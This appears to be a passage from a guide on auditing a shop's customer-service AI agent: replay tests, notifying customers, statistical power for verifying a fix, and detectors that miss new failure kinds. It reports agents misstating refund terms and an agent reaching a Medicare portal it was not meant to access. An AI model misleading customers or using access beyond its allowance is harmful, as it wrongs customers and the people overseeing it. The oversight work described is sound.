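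The shop can use replay to find out whether prompt 32 caused the repeated requests for photographs that its reviewer found in 22 abandoned Spanish claims. The auditors restore each claim to the point just before the first repeated request, then run it five times with prompt 32 and five times with the old prompt, prompt 31, on the same model. This gives 110 attempts per prompt. In a hypothetical result, the agent asks for the photograph again in 71 attempts (65%) with prompt 32 and in 3 (3%) with prompt 31, so the change of prompt accounts for a difference of 62 percentage points.

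Testers evaluate only the agent's next message, because nobody knows how the customer would have answered a different message. They also disconnect the real payment service, or the test could pay refunds twice.

### Telling the people affected

Investigators often want to finish their work before they notify anyone. The Medicare case shows how much time this can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from government emails and text messages:

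| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accesses the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 4 |

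OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. The breach went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 before notifying the agency. The choice of recipient also mattered, because OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day.

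Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure also came late, as it concerned breaches during tests dating back to April. The dates alone don't show when the company learned of the breaches.

Contacting the affected party early can also help the investigation, because they may hold evidence that the investigators lack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials.

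The shop should therefore write to the 96 customers as soon as the reviewers have confirmed their cases, even if the cause is still uncertain. The message should explain what the agent got wrong, give the correct period and name someone to contact. The manager and her legal adviser should decide whether to honour the 30 days the agent promised.

### Testing the fix

The developers correct the refund period in prompt 32. Before releasing it on 16 October, they replay the 96 conversations with both the old and new prompts. This is a good check that the correction works on known cases, but it can't show how the agent treats new customers. The shop also changes its procedure so that a new policy can't take effect until someone has updated the prompt.

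To test the fix, the reviewers compare random runs from before 2 October with random runs from after the release. At a violation rate of 0.5%, the earlier 24,000 runs contain about 120 violations of rule B. The outdated prompt accounts for 96 of them, so the fix should reduce the rate to about 0.1%.

#### How many runs the comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. With 80% power, the shop would miss a real improvement of this size one time in five. For two rates, p₁ before the fix and p₂ after it, the number of runs needed in each period is approximately:

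runs per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. For rule B:

7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.000999) / 0.004² ≈ 2,900

The reviewers would expect to find about 15 violations in the first sample and 3 in the second. At 3,000 runs a month, each sample takes nearly a month to read, so the comparison takes nearly two months. If they read only 1,000 runs from each period, they would expect 5 violations in the first sample and 1 in the second, and the test's statistical power would fall to about 37%. They would probably find no significant difference even if the fix had worked perfectly.

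As with the unflagged runs, reviewers can save time by reading only runs in which the agent mentions refund terms. If there are about 13,000 of these a month, the problem rate among them should fall from about 1.5% to 0.3%, and reading about 940 runs from each period is enough. This assumes that the program selecting the runs still works after the fix.

Reviewers should read both samples in one mixed queue, with the prompt versions hidden, because people who expect a fix to work may judge the later runs more leniently. They still need to see the policy that applied to each run.

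#### When the old detector misses the new failure

Counting the detector's confirmed flags before and after the fix would be much quicker, but it can give a false result. The auditors developed the detector with examples of the old failure, most of which contained a wrong number of days. Suppose prompt 32 corrects the number but leads the agent to tell some customers that the 14 days run from the order date, when they run from delivery. The message now contains the right number, and the detector catches only one in ten of these errors:

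| Per month | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Old kinds of misstatement | 200 | 40 |
| New kind of misstatement | 0 | 160 |
| All misstatements | 200 | 200 |
| Misstatements the detector catches | 180 | 52 |

The detector's count falls by 71%, although the agent misleads as many customers as before. Reviewers would discover this from the random samples, because they would find about 15 violations in each. The auditors have to validate the detector on newly labelled runs before they rely on it again, as they do after any change of prompt.

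A fix can also cause harm unrelated to the original rule. Prompt 32 corrected the refund period but caused the photograph problem, which even a perfect detector for rule B would have missed. After every fix, the auditors should repeat their exploratory counts, such as abandoned claims by language, and the reviewers should note anything odd in the runs they read.

Until the second sample is complete, the lead auditor records the finding as "corrected, not yet verified". If the violation rate has fallen as expected, she closes the finding and opens a separate one for the photographs. If it hasn't, the finding stays open and the developers have to look for another cause.
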